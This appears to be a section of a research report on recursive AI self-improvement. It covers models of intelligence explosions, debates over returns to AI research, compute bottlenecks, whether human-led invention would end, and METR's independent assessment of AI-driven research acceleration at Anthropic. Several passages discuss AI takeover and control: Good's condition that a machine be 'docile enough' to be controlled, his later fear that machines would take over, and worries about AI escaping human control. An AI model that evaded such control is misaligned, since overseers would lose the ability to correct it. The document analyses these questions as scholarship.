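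Ord proves that capability reaches infinity on a definite date only if the gains add up without limit and the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time. The rounds must therefore shrink fast enough. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so capability never reaches infinity. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years, and even the same gain every round would be sufficient. A vertical asymptote therefore depends much more on how fast the rounds shrink than on how much each one achieves.

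Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a simple model of this kind in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals. He supposed that AI took over the research behind the doublings and ran on the faster computers, so that each doubling of speed would halve the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the second takes 12, the third 6 and the fourth 3. The total approaches 48 months, so in the model computing speed becomes infinite at month 48.

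Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first three doublings end at month 42, when speed has risen eightfold. The next two take three months each, so by month 48 speed has risen 32-fold, compared with fourfold without any feedback. From then on it doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. That is still extremely fast, but it is exponential growth, with no single moment that stands out.

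A floor of this kind seems very likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that a single training run can currently take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing model after its main training, but it is unclear how much this will help. Other loops take anywhere from seconds, for an agent rewriting its own scaffolding, to decades, for developing a new way of making chips. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same.

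*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives the same limit from a different model. The model uses the reproduction number from epidemiology, R, to measure how many times over a small gain reproduces itself in the next development cycle. If a cycle lasts τ years, the gain can multiply by at most R per cycle, so its growth rate cannot exceed (ln R)/τ. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, the gain doubles every six months at best. More money and more researchers can bring growth closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher R can raise it.

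Self-improvement could bring rapid change even without running away. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the case for an explosion its most careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as the cleverest human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

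1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is itself a machine, and that blind evolution produced it. The second premise depends on people reaching AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible.

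The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability after fifty improvements is about 117 times its starting level. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, and the machines would go on designing better machines forever without reaching AI++.

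David Thorstad, also a philosopher, attacks the thesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He first argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude needs strong evidence, and he finds little. One reply is that such growth has a precedent. Michael Kremer, an economist, found in 1993 that for most of the past million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth. This shows that growth driven by a feedback loop can accelerate for a very long time. But population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so the precedent supports Thorstad at least as much as it supports the reply.

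His best-known objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Defenders of the explosion accept this, since β measures that difficulty. They reply that the workforce would now grow by itself, and that the question is whether it would grow fast enough, which requires λ to exceed β. The 18-fold figure alone isn't enough to determine whether it does.

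Thorstad adds that one slow component can hold up a whole process, that hardware has physical limits, and that enormous increases in computing have often brought only modest improvements. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power produced a roughly steady rise in Elo ratings. Ord's work contains a good answer to the chess example, which is that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. Measured in odds, the same rise is exponential, and it is unclear which scale better reflects intelligence. Physical limits do rule out infinite intelligence, but AI++ only has to be far more intelligent than humans.

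I think the most damaging objection concerns Chalmers's evidence. He observes that modest differences in ability between human designers seem to make large differences to what they can design. Thorstad answers that this is evidence only about a small range near the human level, whereas the argument needs the thesis to hold at every step in a long series of improvements. Ord reaches a similar view from the mathematics, because whether a process explodes depends on its returns over the entire range, not just the part people have measured. Unlike cruder versions of the argument, Chalmers's does not require sudden improvement. By "soon after" he means within decades, so a minimum time for each generation of AI would not undermine his conclusion.

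### Does the loop sustain itself?

Researchers usually estimate the returns as the ratio λ/β. When growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both of which they can measure at least roughly. The ratio passes 1 exactly when r does, but the two values otherwise differ. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and r is 1.2.

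Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) took this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that full automation of AI research could well overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, report later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Those are large conditions, and the estimates come from limited data on research done by humans and apply only after AI has taken over all of the research.

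Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two effects that a single equation omits. Research in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They also find that tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this if the rest are automated fast enough. This partly answers Thorstad's point about slow components, but only in theory, since nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

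Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is strong enough now, with people still doing much of the work. They multiply three quantities:

1. the return to research, which is the ratio above;
2. the percentage gain in research effort from one more unit of AI capability;
3. the gain in capability from better algorithms.

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if people add no more researchers or computing. The team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They put the first quantity at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They put the third at 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. This means a model one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

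To see how close the laboratories are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period found no clear gain in engineers' productivity, but engineers at Anthropic have more recently reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, so the real gain per point is probably even lower.

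However, the threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. According to one estimate the team cites, AI efficiency improves tenfold a year if every kind of software progress is counted. Using that figure instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. METR (2026), the AI evaluation organisation where two of the co-authors work, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and says that nobody can rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

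Ramez Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Most of the difference between these estimates could come from how much one trusts engineers' reports. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using those numbers in the 16-point comparison gives a gain of only 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

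Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he doubts this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. Closing the loop and starting an explosion are different events, though people often assume they are the same. Cunningham and colleagues trace this assumption back to Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines. He would be wrong if the loop closed with r = 0.8. A loop that still includes people could also accelerate if AI's help grew fast enough.

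Current evidence suggests that the loop does not yet sustain itself. It is a much weaker guide to the next few years, because the gain per point has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

The discussion so far has considered only labour, but AI research also needs computers to test ideas on, and a million automated researchers would have to share them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

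How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour and computing have equal weight, the supply of computing is fixed, and labour increases a million times. In the standard formula, output rises about 250,000-fold if the elasticity is 2. If it is 1/2, output less than doubles because the fixed supply of computing limits it.

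Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace computing in one version of their model, but not in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible if the second version is right, but they regard the question as open. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and a large automated workforce might get much better at this.

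Some algorithmic advances may also be useless without more computing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training computing to exploit them. If computing stopped growing, capability would reach a limit however much the algorithms improved. They suggest that past discoveries may fit this pattern because laboratories expected more computing every year and had little reason to look for methods that didn't need it.

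A bottleneck in computing need not end the acceleration, since AI can help design chips and its earnings can pay for more of them. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration at about 50%. It gives about 65% for improvements in chip technology alone and about 80% for the production of more chips. These are judgements rather than measurements, but their order is interesting given Ord's work on generation time, because software improvements can go back into research almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years. The loops that seem most likely to keep going are therefore also the slowest. They also depend on public consent. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

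### A moment or a period?

If rounds of self-improvement have a minimum length, capability does not become infinite on any date, so there is no longer a mathematical reason to speak of a single moment. Ord thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as the system approaches some limit. That limit might come from the laws of physics, but it might equally come from the training data or the type of network, in which case it would be far below the best intelligence possible.

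The single moment could instead be when the loop first becomes strong enough to sustain itself. In Burtsev's model, this happens when the reproduction number passes 1, but people might not notice. Amplification starts slowly, so at first it would look like ordinary progress. A laboratory could also advance rapidly without crossing the threshold, by buying a great many chips. If improvements spread between competitors, the industry as a whole can cross the threshold while every company in it is still below. The crossing may also be temporary, because progress within one approach to AI gets harder until the number falls below 1 again.

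Different abilities would probably also take off at different times. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, since AI learns fastest where a program can check the answer. AI could advance quickly in software and mathematics and slowly elsewhere. Even within AI research, a burst of progress could stall on the parts that machines do not improve. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing, reducing one's use to zero only doubles the overall efficiency.

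A chart may also show a singularity only because of the scale it uses. If a system goes from getting 99% of its tasks right to 99.9% and then 100%, the average number of tasks between errors goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity. That measure shows a singularity even though accuracy has only risen to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, has a similar weakness, because it could become infinite while a system still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test.

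In a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that "a series of transformative societal changes" may describe the future better than one great step. This fits Kurzweil's use of "singularity" for a period much better than the popular picture of a single moment. The period could be short by historical standards, perhaps a few years, and change could be very fast during parts of it. Its most distinct moment would be the inflexion point, where growth begins to slow, but people could identify it only afterwards.

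## How does the argument run from self-improving AI to the end of human-led invention?

Even if self-improvement made machines far more capable than people, that would not determine who does the inventing afterwards. I. J. Good linked self-improvement to the end of human-led invention in his 1965 essay on ultraintelligent machines. Most versions of the argument go back to one sentence in that essay, which writers often quote without its ending.

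### Good's sentence and its condition

Good concluded from the intelligence explosion that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's word "need" means that people could stop inventing and still have new inventions. It doesn't imply that they would stop or that machines would stop them.

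Good's condition that the machine be docile matters just as much. If people control the machine, they can tell it what to work on and refuse to use what it produces. In the case Good described, people give up the labour of inventing but keep a large say in its direction. If the machine is not docile, people must still invent at least one more thing themselves, a means of controlling it.

Elsewhere in the essay, Good predicted that the machine would be "the last invention that man need make", without the condition that it be docile. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. "At this stage there would unquestionably be an explosive development in science", he wrote. This was a bigger step, because it went from the design of machines to the whole of science. People still make the request in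 this scenario, so they keep some part in the process.

By 1998 Good no longer expected the machines to be docile. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat found a biographical note that Good wrote that year for an award, and he describes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. Good had opened his essay by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, but in the note he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

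### What happened to "need"

Vernor Vinge quoted the whole sentence in 1993 but rejected its condition. He thought people could no more use such a machine as their tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the claim more cautiously in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), writing that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make" because it would do research better than any human and possibly better than all humans together. He said the designers would have to give the machine a friendly top-level goal, rather than making docility the condition. He argued that a machine with such a goal would have no reason to change it, since changing it would make the goal harder to achieve.

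Bostrom restored the condition when he quoted Good in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Bookmate reproduces. But in *Nick Bostrom*, an interview by Vikas Shah, he again calls AI the last invention "we'll ever need to make", then describes the change as "a handing over of the baton". A relay runner stops running after handing over the baton, so the image implies that humans would stop inventing, while "need" implies only that they would no longer have to invent.

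Barrat complains that writers almost always leave out Good's condition. The complaint fits Chalmers and organism.earth's page *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, which both end the quotation just before it. But Barrat's own title, *Our Final Invention*, leaves out Good's word "need", so it reads as a forecast that people will stop inventing, whereas Good said only that they would no longer have to. In the text Barrat is closer to Good, writing that people would not have to invent anything else, though he adds that machines would meet all their needs.

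Two phrases from 2026 are narrower than Good's but more categorical, because they omit "need" and his condition. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, by researchers in China about "the last AI built by humans", a system that could create its own successors. The preprint ranks AI systems on five levels of self-improvement, with people leading most of the development at the lower levels. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that many people worry the latest models "may be among the last ever made by humans". Both phrases concern only AI, so people could build their last AI and still go on inventing bridges and vaccines for centuries.

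### The argument as premises

The inference from a self-improving machine to the end of human-led invention needs four premises:

1. Inventing is an intellectual activity.
2. Machines will come to surpass people in all intellectual activities.
3. Whoever does a job better and more cheaply gets the job.
4. No stage of invention requires a person.
5. So machines will plan and apply all research, and people will no longer lead invention.

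Good's passage contains the first two claims, since he counted the design of machines as one intellectual activity among many. The third claim is about economics. Without it, machines might invent better than people do and still not be used. The fourth is about law, authority and judgement. Without it, a government could reserve part of the process for people, however good the machines became.

The first premise is only partly true, because inventing also includes physical work such as growing cells, welding prototypes and testing whether paint peels. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, but not manual skills. A defender of the argument can assume either that capable robots do the physical work or that machines direct people to do it. In the second case, people still do some of the work of inventing, but they don't lead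 it.

### Four roles in an invention

"Leading" is also too vague, because an invention usually involves several kinds of decision. For a new malaria vaccine, a government or a charity chooses the aim, a scientist conceives a way to provoke immunity, and laboratories make and test the vaccine. Regulators, doctors and patients then decide on its use. Invention is human-led if people hold a deciding role in it, and different people can hold each role. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly demand that anyone who writes about autonomous self-improvement specify how much people are involved and where.

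| Role | Premise that threatens it most | Why people might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim | 4, that no stage requires a person | People who pay for an invention or live with it have a claim to choose it |
| Conceiving the idea | 2, that machines surpass people | Machines may stay weaker in some fields |
| Doing the work | 3, that the better and cheaper party gets the job | Machines may be scarce, or bad at physical tasks |
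| Deciding on its use | 4, that no stage requires a person | Laws and owners can insist on human consent |

The second and third premises give little reason to think people would lose the first and last roles, because people seldom hold those roles by being the best at them. A couple who hire an architect decide how many bedrooms they want, although the architect knows far more about houses. A machine could take over that sort of decision only if people handed it over or could no longer keep it. Good's condition rules out the second possibility.

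In a small experiment in early 2026, a person set the aim of the research and an AI agent carried it out. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had built a chatbot that took just over two hours to train, and he asked an agent called Autoresearch to speed up the training. Within a week the agent had reduced the time to one hour and 39 minutes. "I didn't touch anything," he told the newspaper. The agent found ideas that Karpathy had missed, though none were very novel, and did all the work of testing them. The same article describes people as increasingly playing "the role only of research director", but directing research is most of what people usually mean by leading it.

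### From creative to better at everything

The popular definition of the singularity requires only that AI be creative and develop itself, but the argument's second premise requires it to surpass people at every intellectual activity. An AI can be creative in one field without meeting the second requirement. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a new way to multiply matrices but could not have run a clinical trial.

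The second premise is stronger than the argument needs. A machine has to surpass people only in the activities that invention uses, so it could be bad at writing jokes and still take over chemistry. But those activities are more varied than they look. The Hindustan Times article suggests that it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers that a laboratory might want as training data.

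People have often guessed wrong about which tasks will stay human. Good wrote that "man has the advantage in imagination" and the machine in routine calculation (quoted on organism.earth), presumably with the computers of the 1960s in mind. Designing algorithms looked like one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve began doing it in 2025. Even if machines never master some task, people might not stay in the lead. For example, a machine could still be in charge of a project in which a person's only remaining contribution, though necessary, is to negotiate for some papers on its behalf.

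### From AI research to all research

Bostrom called faster progress in every other field an "immediate consequence" of superintelligence. He expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including cures for ageing and machines that build things molecule by molecule. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly claims that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

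The step from self-improving AI to the end of human-led invention is easy to justify if the machine is already superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because his definition includes practically every field. It is much harder to justify if the machine has only become very good at improving AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that changing one component of a system need not improve its general research ability. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could cause an explosive jump from human-level AI to superintelligence, particularly if systems can improve themselves without help "over an extended range of capabilities". The conclusion about invention depends on how wide that range is.

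*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) provides a useful way to measure how far self-improving AI is from ending human-led invention. In a software explosion, AI improves the programs and training methods behind AI, using existing chips. In the second type, AI also improves chip technology. In the third, the full-stack explosion, AI also takes over and expands chip production.

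A software explosion could start soonest, but it gives the least support to the conclusion that human-led invention would end. It could finish without AI learning much about malaria, and people would have lost the lead only in software. To improve chips, machines would also have to invent in physics, chemistry and optics, and to expand production they would need new factories, power supplies and robots. By the end of a full industrial explosion, it would be hard to find a branch of engineering in which people clearly led. But even this covers only what AI needs for its own growth, and someone would still have to explain why machines would also take over research on crops or heart disease.

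Many fields also test ideas far more slowly than AI research does. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four to find the compound and six for trials in patients. A machine that finds the compound instantly cuts the total to six years, so development is less than twice as fast. Arguments about the singularity often fail to separate the claim that every science would explode along with AI from the claim that people would lose the lead. Slow testing is a good objection to the first claim but a weak one to the second. If machines choose the disease, design the drug and plan the trial, the research is not human-led, even if the trials still take six years.

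### Who gets the work, and who sets the aim

The third premise assumes that people will use whatever is better and cheaper. Vinge thought competition would make them, since every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures somebody else gets it first. This is plausible for a single task, but it doesn't follow that machines will do every task they can. According to the Hindustan Times article, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will be able to build its successor unaided before 2029 at 60%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also discusses systems "capable of fully building their own successors". A laboratory with such a system might still have people work on the successor.

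Machines also need chips, which are limited. Data centres have to divide their capacity between paying customers, training new models and open-ended research, so an hour of machine research takes capacity from other uses, even if no one earns a wage for it. While machines are scarce, people may keep some of the work because they give up less by doing it than machines would, which economists call comparative advantage.

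The least secure step in the argument is from AI doing the work to AI choosing the aim. Yang, a researcher, told Der Spiegel (2026) that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks itself. He doesn't think today's models can do this, and even a system that could would still start with an aim given by a person.

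But a single instruction can leave many decisions open. A machine told to cure cancer would have to decide which cancers to study first, which side effects to accept and how much to spend on rare cases. A human researcher would normally settle many of these questions while doing the work. If the machine settles all of them, people still choose the aim but have very little influence on the result.

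Bostrom describes how people could hand over the remaining decisions too. If they were unsure how to judge an outcome, they could ask the superintelligence to estimate what they would think after very long and careful reflection. The answer might well be better than their own first opinion. It would still depend on their values, but no living person would have made the decision. Whether that counts as human leadership depends on whether leading means supplying the values or making the choice.

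### What each definition implies

The conclusion also depends on which singularity people have in mind.

| Definition of the singularity | What it implies for human-led invention |
|---|---|
| AI becomes creative and starts to develop itself | Machines conceive some ideas and do some of the work, at least in AI research. Nothing follows about aims or use |
| The loop closes, and AI builds its successors without people | People no longer lead the building of AI. Other fields depend on further steps |
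| Technological change accelerates | Inventions come faster, whoever makes them |
| Good's intelligence explosion | People need not invent. They keep control if the machine is docile |
| Superintelligence arrives | Machines can do research better in practically every field. Designers choose their first goals |
| Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines | Merged minds invent, so there may be no separate human or machine side to lead |
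| Vinge's prediction horizon | Nobody can tell whether people go on leading |
| Vinge's remark of 2001, that the creative impetus would no longer be ours | Human-led invention ends by definition |
| The rate of progress becomes infinite | Nothing follows about who makes the progress |

Only Vinge's 2001 remark contains the full conclusion, because it includes the end of human-led invention in the definition of "singularity". Anyone who uses that definition cannot present the end of human-led invention as a finding. They would have to show that such a singularity is coming, which requires all the premises above.

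Vinge's two statements are also hard to reconcile. If everything past the horizon is unknowable, we can't know that people will have stopped leading invention. He could fairly reply that we can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps, as with Deep Blue's victory. But he would then have to give up the claim that nothing past the horizon can be predicted, and he would still need evidence for his forecast that people will no longer lead invention.

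Ray Kurzweil's merger seems to avoid the problem, since people would become part of whatever does the inventing. Vinge also took this possibility seriously, calling it intelligence amplification, but he saw that not everyone would be amplified to the same degree, or at all. He worried that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". In the best outcome he could imagine, humans become their own successors, and the people who stay as they are receive kind treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Those people would lose their leadership much as they would in a takeover by machines, although people of a kind would still be inventing.

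### The argument at its strongest

A careful defender would give up the popular definition and avoid relying on any single moment. The argument could then run as follows:

1. Machines will become better than people at every task that invention involves, including running laboratories, judging results and working out what people want.
2. Machines will be so cheap and plentiful that a person in a deciding role slows the work or makes it worse.
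3. Companies and states that keep people in those roles will lose to rivals that do not.
4. No law or agreement will restrain all the rivals.
5. So people will give up the deciding roles in nearly all important invention, including the choice of aims.

This version does not require an explosion. If r is below 1 and progress gradually slows, machines could still reach the required level, only later. It also does not require machines to rebel, because people could hand over each decision for a sensible reason. Amateurs could go on inventing, since the claim covers nearly all important invention rather than all invention. The Hindustan Times article describes a possible end point in AI research, in which models train models, set their goals and check their safety.

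The argument no longer relies on Good's "need". People stop leading because it has become too expensive, even if they would rather continue. Both Good in 1998 and Vinge in 1993 thought competition would create this kind of pressure. Vinge expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

But the third and fourth premises are about people and institutions, and better machines alone cannot make them true. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, treats even starting recursive self-improvement as a choice that one party makes while another faces the same choice. He argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about likely outcomes.

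Competition also creates much more pressure to automate some roles than others. A company that insisted on people writing all its code could fall years behind, while one that automated everything except its directors' choice between three possible products might be delayed by an afternoon. The third premise is therefore convincing for doing the work and fairly convincing for conceiving ideas. For choosing aims and deciding on use, it holds only if those choices become so frequent, or so hard to understand, that human approval takes up a large share of the time.

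## How much of AI research do machines lead today?

The pressure to automate research is probably strongest inside AI companies. Their researchers work mostly in code, programs can check much of what they produce, and each company fears that a rival will get a better model first. If machines are leading research anywhere, AI research is a likely place. But most of the good evidence is about speed, and AI can make research much faster while people still make every important decision.

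### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Nearly all the figures on this subject come from companies describing themselves. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

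METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues also used. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

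This result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's use of data from newer, then-unreleased models. Someone who followed only public releases would therefore have seen the trend later and in a weaker form.

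METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement very uncertain. It is confident that the growth of training compute did not speed up, which rules out the most obvious other cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

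The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the pace of progress, not its share of the research. Suppose progress used to run at a pace of 1 and now runs at 2. If AI supplies 80% of that increase, the pace without it would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI could have this effect as an assistant, without choosing any projects itself.

METR's finding on who leads is much more modest. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although they described "signs of life" in more autonomous work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites one researcher who recalled that staff used to leave some ideas untested because each experiment took a day or two to set up. With AI's help, they now test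 many more. In this example, AI does more of the work, but people still supply the ideas.

### How firm is the doubling?

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the estimate. As Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. One such assumption is how task difficulty is distributed, which affects whether solving a few very hard tasks counts as a small advance or a huge one. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

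Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also lists reasons why the estimated doubling could be too high or too low. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look impressive. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models were in practice. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see.

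The evidence that AI caused the speed-up is weaker than the evidence that the speed-up happened. One of the researchers METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In a reply to the assessment, Tadepalli argued that computing for experiments explains much of it. METR's exclusion of training computing does not address this objection, because laboratories also use chips to try out ideas, and computing for that purpose can grow quickly while training computing grows at its usual pace.

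The effects of AI help and of more computing for experiments may also be impossible to separate. Suppose a team can write the code for ten experiments a week and has enough chips to run ten. Doubling only the code or only the chips changes nothing, but doubling both allows twenty experiments. The whole gain could then be credited to either one. If Anthropic's research works even partly like this, the share in "80% due to AI" has no single correct value, and Tadepalli and METR could both be describing the same events accurately.

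Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. That material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a critic like Tadepalli would need.

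Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable safety argument, and also a convenient one for a company that was preparing to go public. He said Anthropic would share its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy.

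Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, so some details of the process matter. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It deserves credit for disclosing all this.

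### What Anthropic had said in August

Three months earlier, Anthropic had given the public a lower figure. In its August Risk Report, a public assessment of its models' dangers, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa describes a more tentative private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

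The difference between 1.97 and "not yet by a factor of 2" may be too small to argue about. The two groups were also not always measuring the same thing. Anthropic's factor of two compares research with AI to research without it, while METR's headline figure compares this year's progress with progress in earlier years, when researchers already had some help from AI. In the example above, progress doubled although AI made it only 1.7 times as fast.

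The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for the acceleration of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. Only Anthropic could answer the question of how much research had accelerated, and for some months the public had a more reassuring account than the one inside the company.

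### Trying to measure uplift directly

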